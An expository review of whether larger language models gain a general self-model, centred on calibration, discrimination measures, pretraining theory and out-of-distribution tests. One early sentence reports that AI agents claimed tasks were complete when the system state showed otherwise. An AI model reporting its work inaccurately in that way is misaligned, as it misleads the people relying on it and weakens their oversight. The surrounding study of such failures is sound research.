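# Does scaling give language models a general self-model? What counts as evidence

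## What is being asked, and the measures it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next fragment of text from the text before it. Scaling means giving the model more parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), more training data, or more computation during training. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe how prediction error then falls as a power law, roughly in proportion to computation raised to a small negative exponent, which was between −0.07 and −0.35 in the first studies. At an exponent of −0.1, ten times the computation lowers the error by about a fifth.

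Larger models answer more questions correctly, but that doesn't mean they are better at telling which questions they can answer. Telling this would take a self-model, which here means any mechanism that lets a model correctly answer questions about its own behaviour and abilities, and doesn't imply consciousness. Such questions include whether the model can solve a particular integral, whether the proof it has just written is sound, and whether it would choose the same option on a second try. A self-model is general if it still works on kinds of task for which nobody trained or tuned the model to judge itself.

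Psychologists study the human counterpart as metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to decide what to do next. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain that monitoring matters for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, because an agent has to recognise what it does not know, when to check a fact and when it has finished. They cite agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not.

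Accuracy alone cannot show that a model has this ability. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two imaginary models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one signals doubt on its wrong answers, only that model's users know which tenth of its answers to check. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) had eleven openly available models answer multiple-choice questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of a set of grade-school science questions right, but its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 51% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

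The most accurate system need not be the best judge of itself. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, but a human tester with 70.5% accuracy had the smallest average gap between confidence and success, 5.3 percentage points against Gemini's 8.6. One person's results on 200 questions are weak evidence about people in general, but they show that accuracy and calibration can produce different rankings. Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, though these included dozens of capability scores.

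### Three criteria, and what each should rule out

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish the claim that error falls with computation, which anyone can check, from the stronger claim that new cognitive abilities appear as error falls. They object that the stronger claim never specifies which abilities will appear, or when. "Scaling produces a self-model" is a claim of the stronger kind, so it needs a test that people agree on beforehand. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro asks sceptics about machine intelligence for criteria that can be tested, that apply equally to humans and animals, and that don't change once a system has met them. People who believe in machine intelligence should provide such criteria too.

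One proposed criterion is confidence that stays calibrated out of distribution. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels. This should hold even on tasks unlike those used to train or adjust the confidence, because otherwise a model could pass by memorising its success rates. For example, it might learn during training that it gets about 80% of trivia questions right, and then report 80% confidence on every trivia question. Memorised rates would not help it on a topic for which it hadn't learned one.

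Another criterion is that the model's verification accuracy, the share of its own answers it correctly judges as right or wrong, should be at least as high as its generation accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. This should rule out confidence based only on the question, because a model that judges only by how hard the topic seems must give the same verdict on a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

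Taken literally, though, the threshold is much too easy to meet. A model that is right on 70% of questions and approves everything it writes also scores 70% as a verifier. One that is right on 30% and rejects everything scores 70% too, far above its generation accuracy. The criterion is informative only if the model judges equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or if it is reported with a measure of how well the judgements separate the two. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-verification did not improve steadily with parameter count across the models tested.

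The remaining criterion is success on novel operators without shortcuts. A prompt might define a ◇ b as a² − b and ask for (4 ◇ 3) ◇ 5, which is 164. The model cannot have stored the success rate or the answers for a newly invented rule, so the test should exclude recall. The 2024 forum post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes the concern behind this criterion, François Chollet's view that language models only seem to reason because they have seen so many similar problems. As evidence, it cites block-stacking puzzles on which even the largest models of the time scored almost nothing once researchers disguised the wording. A later note in the post reports that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the disguised puzzles, so the early failures are a poor guide to what models can do now.

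Operator problems measure reasoning, however, and a model could solve them all without being able to judge its own reliability, just as a pocket calculator does arithmetic. They can help test self-knowledge if researchers also ask the model to predict how well it will apply the new rule, or to check its own answers under it.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers N questions. Let pᵢ be its confidence in answer i, a number from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

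$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score works answer by answer, as the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

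$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+}=p^{-})$$

Here p⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and p⁻ that of the wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A's stated confidence is 70% on every answer. Model B's is 95% on its seven right answers and 40% on its three wrong ones.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
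| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.155 | 1 | about 0.05 |

All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the gap is zero. B's answers fall in two bins. The seven right answers have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 1, and the three wrong ones have confidence 0.4 and accuracy 0, so the weighted average gap is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.155. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, while B always gives the right answer higher confidence. A's Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21, and B's is (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.4²)/10, or just under 0.05.

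So A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence carries no information about any individual answer. B is far more useful, even though it is less well calibrated. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for never reporting ECE by itself.

B's fault is also easier to fix. With some graded answers, anyone can remove the calibration error by relabelling its 95% as 100% and its 40% as 0%. Relabelling doesn't help A, because A gives every answer the same confidence. Shen proves that a correction that keeps the order of the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged. But the correction needs graded answers from the task in question, and one fitted on one task may not suit another. Shen fitted a "temperature", a single number that pulls all of a model's confidences towards or away from 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best value was 0.97 on the science questions, which is almost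 no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Putting all ten of B's answers into one bin lowers its ECE from 0.155 to 0.085, because overconfidence on the wrong answers partly cancels underconfidence on the right ones. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), switching from equal-width bins to bins with equal numbers of answers raised the ECE of Claude Fable 5.1 from 0.073 to 0.123 and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156. Both models state their confidence mostly in a few round numbers. Small differences in ECE between studies that use different bins therefore mean very little.

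The Brier score can improve through accuracy alone. A model that always states its own average accuracy, a, scores a(1 − a) without using any information about individual answers. That is 0.21 at 70% accuracy, 0.09 at 90%, and 0.0475 at 95%, which is slightly better than Model B's score. A falling Brier score across larger models is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that it falls faster than a(1 − a).

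### Three explanations for the same improvement

Suppose that larger models have better confidence scores. One explanation is that they have a general self-model. A second is that they have a better sense of which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues raised this possibility in a footnote to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). A third is that the models' confidence stayed the same while their accuracy rose towards it.

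The shared-difficulty explanation is harder to exclude than it looks. A model could answer 100 arithmetic problems and 100 riddles, get 90 of the problems and 30 of the riddles right, and give its confidence as 90% on every problem and 30% on every riddle. Its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.81. Both scores look excellent, but the model would only have told arithmetic from riddles, and its AUROC within either half would be 0.5. A good score on a mixed benchmark may reflect little more than an ability to tell types of question apart.

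Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, define "individuated metacognition" as a model's capacity to assess its own abilities question by question, without using those abilities, in a way that is specific to that model and goes beyond any signal all models share. They looked for it in 20 models and did not find it. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, came to a similar view by training models to forecast success from the question alone. Llama3.1-8B forecast its own success with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B forecast Llama's success with 69.0% accuracy. If another model can forecast a model's successes as well as the model itself can, the forecast need not involve self-knowledge.

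The fixed-confidence explanation is cruder, and Shen's results show how far it can go. The median stated confidence lay between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions, whatever the model's size. These are the Qwen2.5 models on the science questions, before any correction:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
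| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

Calibration error falls about twentyfold as the models get larger. Shen's explanation is that accuracy rises towards a constant level of confidence, and that the larger models hedge no more than the small ones. This seems to account for most of the gain in calibration, so calibration error alone would overstate how much self-knowledge grows with size. But a constant level of confidence can't explain the modest gain in discrimination, with AUROC rising from about 0.52 to 0.66.

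Newer and larger models can show the same near-constant confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests six frontier models on matching texts to their authors' ages. DeepSeek V4 stated 88% confidence on average, with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. Across the six models, stated confidence predicted which model had produced it better than it predicted whether the answer was right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 30 models. Among those tuned to follow instructions, ECE could fall as accuracy rose, but the link between the confidence they expressed in words and their internal probabilities did not improve.

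The explanations predict different results. If confidence is fixed, AUROC should stay near 0.5, and calibration should get worse again on any task hard enough to lower accuracy. If models share a sense of difficulty, AUROC can be high, but another model's confidence should predict a model's successes just as well as its own. Only the self-model explanation predicts that a model's own confidence will predict its successes better than another model's confidence does on the same questions.

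### Where the confidence comes from

All these measures take a confidence number as given, and there are at least four ways to get one.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its output. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the product of those probabilities along an answer is the probability of that answer. This works well when the answer is a single letter, but it goes wrong in free text, where the probability is split between "Washington" and "George Washington" even though they are the same answer. Many companies also do not release the full probabilities. Moran and Whiting add that a reasoning model, which writes out its working first, may settle on its final answer in that working, so that the last token's probability reflects little of the original doubt.

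Stated confidence avoids these obstacles, since one can ask any model for a number. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the result depends on how the prompt is worded, and that it doesn't separate whether the model has information about its uncertainty from whether it reports that information accurately. A model can do well on output probabilities and badly on stated confidence, or the reverse. Van Duijn and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that models are mostly overconfident when they state a number.

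Repeated sampling asks a model the same question many times and counts how often its answers agree. Agreement is coarse, since five samples allow only five levels, and it measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to compare agreement with stated confidence using AUROC, which needs only a ranking, not a true probability.

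The last method is a trained probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and learns from graded examples to predict whether an answer is right. A successful probe shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from its own training rather than from the model.

Anyone who claims that confidence improves with model size has to specify which signal of confidence they mean, because the signals differ. Some studies compare several. For example, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to output probabilities, stated numbers, verbal expressions of confidence and repeated sampling.

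Timing matters as much as method. Finlay and colleagues separate confidence before the model starts reasoning from confidence after it has answered. With x for the question, z for the written reasoning, ŷ for the answer and c = 1 for success, the two quantities are

$$p_{\text{before}}=P(c=1\mid x),\qquad p_{\text{after}}=P(c=1\mid x,z,\hat{y})$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before each attempt, the correct confidence is 60%. Afterwards, confidence should be high on the six successful attempts and low on the other four. If it is still 60% every time, the model has not used its work to improve its estimate. Confidence beforehand is closer to what people usually mean by knowing one's limits, since judging an attempt after making it is a form of verification.

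In practice, it is hard to separate a model's prediction of whether it can solve a problem from its attempt to solve it. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a mathematics problem, often solved it and reported how that went. Such a forecast may be accurate, but it comes from trying the problem, so a shorter limit on reasoning could remove that accuracy.

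### What "out of distribution" refers to

Data are out of distribution when they differ from the training data, so the term is meaningful only when the training data are specified. This is easy in a small experiment. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories with almost no spelling mistakes, and added typos to the test text. Misspelt words are clearly out of distribution for a model trained only on those stories, one character at a time.

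Outsiders usually can't do this with a commercial model, because its pretraining data (the text it first learned from) are secret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model may look robust on a supposedly new benchmark only because the benchmark resembles something in its pretraining data.

Language models also have more than one training set. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) sorts experiments by where the data changes: between pretraining and later tuning, between tuning and test, between pretraining and test, or at every step. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define an input as out of distribution with respect to one stage of training if it is unlikely under that stage's data. For example, a coding request in an odd format can be likely under the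 pretraining data but unlikely under the later instruction-tuning data. If the model fails on such a request, it has failed to follow an instruction, but it may still know how to write the code.

For confidence, the relevant set is often the graded questions used to train the confidence estimate. For example, *DRIFT* (2026) trained a probe on one of four question sets and tested it on the others. AUROC mostly stayed between 0.72 and 0.88 when the probe was given only the question. The test questions were new to the probe, but the language model, Qwen2.5-7B, may have been trained on all four sets in pretraining. The result is good evidence that a confidence estimate can carry over between question sets, but it is no evidence about tasks that are new to the model.

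A claim of general self-modelling therefore needs two reference sets: the data from which the model learned the task, and the data from which it, or a probe, learned to judge success. Researchers who train the confidence estimate know the second set. With a closed commercial model they know neither, and the developer may have tuned its confidence on the benchmark they are using. Testing with newly invented operators only partly makes up for not knowing the task data, because the rule may be new but the model has been trained many times on its components, such as squaring and subtraction.

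## What theory says about calibration on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model's confidence may be calibrated even though the model was trained only to predict text. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. Lowering its confidence on those questions is a simple change that would reduce its prediction error on new text, so training should already have made this change if the model is well trained.

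The theory applies to one kind of confidence, which they call semantic confidence. To measure it, an experimenter samples many answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and takes the share of the largest group. For example, a model might answer "What is the capital of France?" 50 times. If 35 answers amount to Paris (some as "Paris", some as "It's Paris"), 10 to Rome and 5 to Berlin, the semantic confidence is 70%. In symbols, let B assign each possible text z to a meaning k, and let p(z | x) be the model's probability of writing z in reply to question x. Then

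$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B(z)=k}p(z\mid x),\qquad \text{confidence}(x)=\max_k \pi_x(k)$$

The model counts as right if the largest group's answer is right. Semantic confidence is thus a form of answer consistency rather than a number in the model's output. It is calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time when 70% of the answers agree.

### Calibration as the absence of an easy gain

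Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p over the texts that actually occur, where p is the model's probability for each text. Take all the questions on which a model's semantic confidence is c, and let a be the share on which its commonest answer is right. Now multiply the probability of every text in the largest group by a factor e^τ, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again sum to 1. The average loss on these questions becomes

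$$L(\tau)=L(0)-a\tau+\ln\bigl(1+c\,(e^{\tau}-1)\bigr)$$

At τ = 0, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this curve is c − a. The curve is convex, so τ = 0 is its lowest point exactly when c = a, meaning the model is calibrated at that level. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best factor is 9/14, or about 0.64. This lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question.

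A model is locally loss-optimal for a set of adjustments if none of them would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that local loss optimality is equivalent to calibration for adjustments like this one, which allow a separate factor at each level of confidence. This is a much weaker condition than being the best possible predictor. A model that knows few capitals can meet it, as long as its answers vary enough that its confidence matches its accuracy.

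They build on *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which studies yes/no predictors. There too, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which the amount that smooth relabelling could still lower the loss gives upper and lower bounds on the calibration error.

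Training is not guaranteed to reach such a point. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped probability curve. One class of points is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other between −1 and 3. Where they overlap, a point is equally likely to belong to either class, so the right probability is 50%. But the fitted curve has to rise through the overlap, so even the best one is badly calibrated. Logistic regression minimises a suitable loss, but none of the curves it can fit includes the correction.

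A large neural network can represent such corrections with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect state-of-the-art networks to have learned them, though they offer this as a heuristic. The argument also requires that training lower the loss on new data. They use this condition to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was so overconfident, because those networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly without reaching a similarly low loss on new images. Language models learn from so much text that their loss on the training data is nearly the same as their loss on new text.

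For language models, the claim that pretraining leaves no easy gains is an assumption. Nakkiran and colleagues state it informally and point to a proof of a weaker result. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) separately derive a similar result. They rescale the probability of every text that the model rates above a fixed threshold, and show that the calibration error at that threshold equals the slope of the loss. If the loss is at a local minimum, the error is zero. This result covers only one threshold, so it is weaker than a low ECE.

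### Which corrections a model can learn

The correction applies to whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. To make Paris answers less likely, it has to start adjusting at the first token, before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this is simple if one quantity is available at each step: the probability g, given the text so far, that the model will end up giving its commonest answer. Each candidate for the next token then gets the multiplier

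$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g$$

and the probabilities are again rescaled to sum to 1.

In the Paris example, e^τ is 9/14. An answer that opens with "Rome" has g = 0 and a multiplier of 1, while one that opens with "Paris" has g = 1 and a multiplier of 0.64. Opening with "It's" doesn't commit the answer to a city, so g is still 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling, the probability of "Paris" falls by a seventh and that of "Rome" rises by a third. The probability of "It's" doesn't change, because the model can make the correction at the next word.

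The proof shows that the correction is easy to express once g is available. Whether training then finds the correction is again conjecture. The condition bears directly on self-modelling because the mechanism works only if a model can forecast, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter to output the model's eventual answers without any working. Each model answered in three styles, giving 15 cases. Calibration error was low in the cases where the adapter could closely predict the model's answers.

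This test needs no answer key, so it can predict whether a model is calibrated on questions to which nobody knows the answers. The evidence is limited, though, because the correlation comes largely from the contrast between reasoning before answering and answering directly. The cases with poor forecasts and high calibration error were those in which the model reasoned first, plus the smallest model answering in full sentences.

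### What the experiments found

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. This prediction doesn't cover models that have had reinforcement learning or similar post-training, because those methods don't minimise cross-entropy loss. It also doesn't cover chain-of-thought, where a model writes out its reasoning first and usually can't predict its answer beforehand.

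Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets (GSM8K and the mostly competition-level OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual sets (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Every prompt contained five worked examples, and each model answered each question 50 times. Models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with chain-of-thought.

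Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. These are the errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with a version of ECE that smooths over neighbouring confidence levels instead of using bins:

| Model and answer style | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
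| Base, chain-of-thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain-of-thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

A model can have an error of 0.95 only if it gives the same answer almost every time and that answer is almost always wrong. These figures may come from an unusual subset of responses, because Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded overlong responses to the short-answer mathematics prompts. The errors of about 0.5 for full sentences don't have this problem and are still very large.

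With chain-of-thought, the base models were underconfident instead. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one tuned to imitate example answers, and one tuned further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The imitation-tuned version, trained with cross-entropy loss, stayed much better calibrated than the DPO version. This suggests that the loss function matters more than instruction tuning as such, although Nakkiran and colleagues blame instruction-tuning procedures in general for the loss of calibration in the abstract of the later conference paper.

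Tuned models don't always fail, either. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) covers 20 models on scientific questions. Instruction tuning had pushed their token probabilities to extremes that carried little information, but answer consistency remained a reliable guide, even on complex reasoning tasks. The theory is compatible with both outcomes because it predicts nothing about models tuned this way, which is a serious gap since most people use tuned models.

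Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often don't disclose how much data and computation they used. Among base models answering directly, they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Among overconfident models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower calibration error, but mostly because higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues did find that calibration improved with size, but on multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability of a single letter.

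So if this kind of calibration is a sign of self-knowledge, half-billion-parameter models have it too, and scaling can't explain it. It is also a limited sign, since the theory doesn't cover discrimination.

### Why the argument stops at the training distribution

Training removes a calibration error only if the error raises the loss on the training data. Strictly, the theory therefore implies calibration only on the training distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that pretraining text is broad enough for models to behave as if they had trained on sets like GSM8K. To be calibrated on several kinds of question at once, a model must also be able to distinguish between them. In their view, TruthfulQA, the set built around common misconceptions, falls outside the training distribution in this sense, so miscalibration there would be consistent with the theory.

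The incentive to correct a model's confidence shrinks as the relevant questions get rarer in the training data. Correcting a model's confidence from 70% to 60% lowers the loss by 0.023 per question. If such questions make up a millionth of the training data, the reduction in average loss is about 0.00000002. If they never occur, the training loss doesn't reward the correction at all.

A better training method could not provide calibration on unseen tasks as well from the training data alone. Suppose a model learns from text written before an election, and someone asks it who will win each of 100 seats. Imagine two worlds in which all the text written before the election is the same, but 90 of the model's predictions turn out right in one world and 30 in the other. The same data and training procedure (with the same random choices) produce the same model, so it names the same winners with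 the same confidence in both worlds.

Let c̄ be its average confidence, and let a₁ and a₂ be its success rates in the two worlds. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so

$$\text{ECE}_1+\text{ECE}_2\;\ge\;|\bar c-a_1|+|\bar c-a_2|\;\ge\;|a_1-a_2|$$

At least one of the two errors must therefore be half of |a₁ − a₂| or more. If the success rates are 90% and 30%, every confidence function is off by at least 30 percentage points in one of the worlds. Always answering 60% achieves this minimum, with an error of 30 points in both. The bound applies whether the confidence is a stated number, a token probability, the agreement among samples or the output of a probe, as long as it depends only on what the two worlds share.

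This rules out a guarantee, but models may still be well calibrated on new tasks because the world has regularities. A model that has learned how often incumbents win may be well calibrated on the next election, provided that elections go on as before. But the argument also limits what we can conclude from a failure. In the world where only 30 predictions come true, the model might have a perfect model of its own workings and lack only the election results.

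Kalai and colleagues describe a case where calibration is possible even though the training data don't contain the truth. In their model of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, each correct answer is drawn independently at random, with every possible answer equally likely. A language model that has never seen a person's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by giving each date a probability of 1/365, but it will still invent birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Calibration is possible here because the assumption that all answers are equally likely fixes in advance how often a guess will be right. In the terms of the election example, this assumption makes a₁ equal to a₂.

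Statistical corrections for changed data also need this kind of extra information. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives a method for cases where only the mix of categories changes. The method has to estimate how much more or less common each category has become. If the inputs themselves change, a correction generally needs the same estimate for every kind of input, which is much harder to obtain. Reweighting the old data cannot correct for inputs that never occurred in it.

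### Dataset shift in practice

Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers well before they studied it in chatbots. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and advertising clicks, and tested them on increasingly altered data. They distorted their two main image sets in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty.

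Good calibration on the original data did not reliably predict good calibration on the altered data. Temperature scaling, the single-number correction that Shen also used, gave a low ECE on clean images, but the ECE rose steeply with distortion. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Averaging several separately trained networks worked best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in some of their networks to see whether capacity was the explanation. The larger networks were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion.

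That last result hasn't held up for newer image models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration was more robust to distortion in larger models and some newer designs, although calibration error still generally rose as distortion increased. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work by Wiles and colleagues, in which larger models and larger pretraining sets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data. One possible reason is that a larger pretraining set leaves fewer test images unfamiliar.

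Anticipating the shift can also improve calibration. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) adds a known type of corruption, at increasing strengths, to the calibration images. One version then uses unlabelled images from the new setting to choose the best match. The method reduced calibration error on several kinds of shift, but it requires a rough guess beforehand about what the new data will be like.

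Tests on language models have often used milder shifts. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tuned Llama3-8B on an easy set of school science questions and tested it on a harder set, another science set and a set of common-sense questions. It reports that its training method kept the model's calibration effective. But all four sets consist of short multiple-choice questions, so the new tasks are much like the old one.

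These successes are consistent with the two-worlds argument. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the rule that connects images to labels stays the same after the shift. The election example is harder because nothing in the training data determines what the rule will be.

### Tasks that the prompt fully defines

For some new tasks, the two worlds can't come apart. In the earlier example, where the prompt defines a ◇ b as a² − b, (4 ◇ 3) ◇ 5 is 164 whatever else is true of the world. Write T(x) for the correct answer to prompt x. The model's chance of success is

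$$s(x)=\Pr\bigl[\text{the model's answer to } x \text{ equals } T(x)\bigr]$$

The prompt fixes T(x), and the model's workings fix the distribution of its answers. Two worlds with the same training data contain the same model, so they also have the same s(x). No missing fact about the world can make the model's confidence wrong. The only uncertainty is whether the model will carry out the computation correctly.

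Two examples from Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difference. In 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", again only if it knew, and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Unlike the birthday, the letters were in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. V3 therefore failed at a computation on information it had. It also failed to recognise that it couldn't do the computation reliably, which is the failure that matters for self-modelling.

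A task can be fully defined without being solvable. Kalai and colleagues also discuss decryption, where the encrypted text can determine the original message even though no feasible computation can recover it. A model can't be accurate on such a task, but it can still be well calibrated by reporting almost no confidence. Fully defined tasks are therefore useful for separating self-knowledge from ability.

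The test is fair only if the prompt determines the answer and the tester selects questions by a rule fixed before anyone sees the results. Without the brackets, 4 ◇ 3 ◇ 5 could mean 164 or 12, and the model couldn't tell from the prompt which one the grader chose. If the tester keeps only the questions that a model got wrong, any confidence above zero will look like overconfidence.

Even if tasks that never occurred in training are a fair test of calibration, the training loss gives no direct reason to expect models to be calibrated on them. Problems with several steps also tend to need chain-of-thought, which made base models less well calibrated even on familiar mathematics. Good calibration on a newly defined task would therefore be more informative than good calibration on trivia. But it could still come from a general rule of thumb, such as lower confidence for longer problems, which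 would work about as well for any other model.

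## How calibration changes as models grow

The best-known study of how calibration changes with size found that larger base models were clearly better calibrated. This is at odds with the idea that well-trained base models are calibrated at every size. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic compared four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same design and were trained on 850 billion tokens, so they differed in little except size.

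### The first evidence that size helps

On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen option. Calibration error fell as the models grew, and it fell further when the prompt included a few solved examples. Across the tasks, calibration error did not noticeably correlate with accuracy. A model with fixed confidence would have had much larger calibration error on hard tasks than on easy ones, so these models must have been less confident on the hard ones.

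Calibration depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it twenty solved examples didn't help. A model can judge which of four options is most likely without being able to tell whether any of them is true.

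For questions without options, they used two other measures. For one of them, P(True), the model writes an answer and is then shown the question and the answer again with the query "true or false?". P(True) is the probability it gives to "true". Without examples, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples improved its calibration but improved its AUROC much less. Most measures of P(True) improved with model size, even though large models' answers were harder than small models' answers for models of every size to judge.

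P(IK), the probability that "I know", comes before any answer. The researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it on TriviaQA, where each model had answered every question 30 times. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two thirds. They then applied the same output to other kinds of task: arithmetic, LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage), writing Python functions, and GSM8K's word problems. These are the results for the 52-billion model, beside those of a version that trained on every set except GSM8K:

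| Test set | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, broad training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, broad training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
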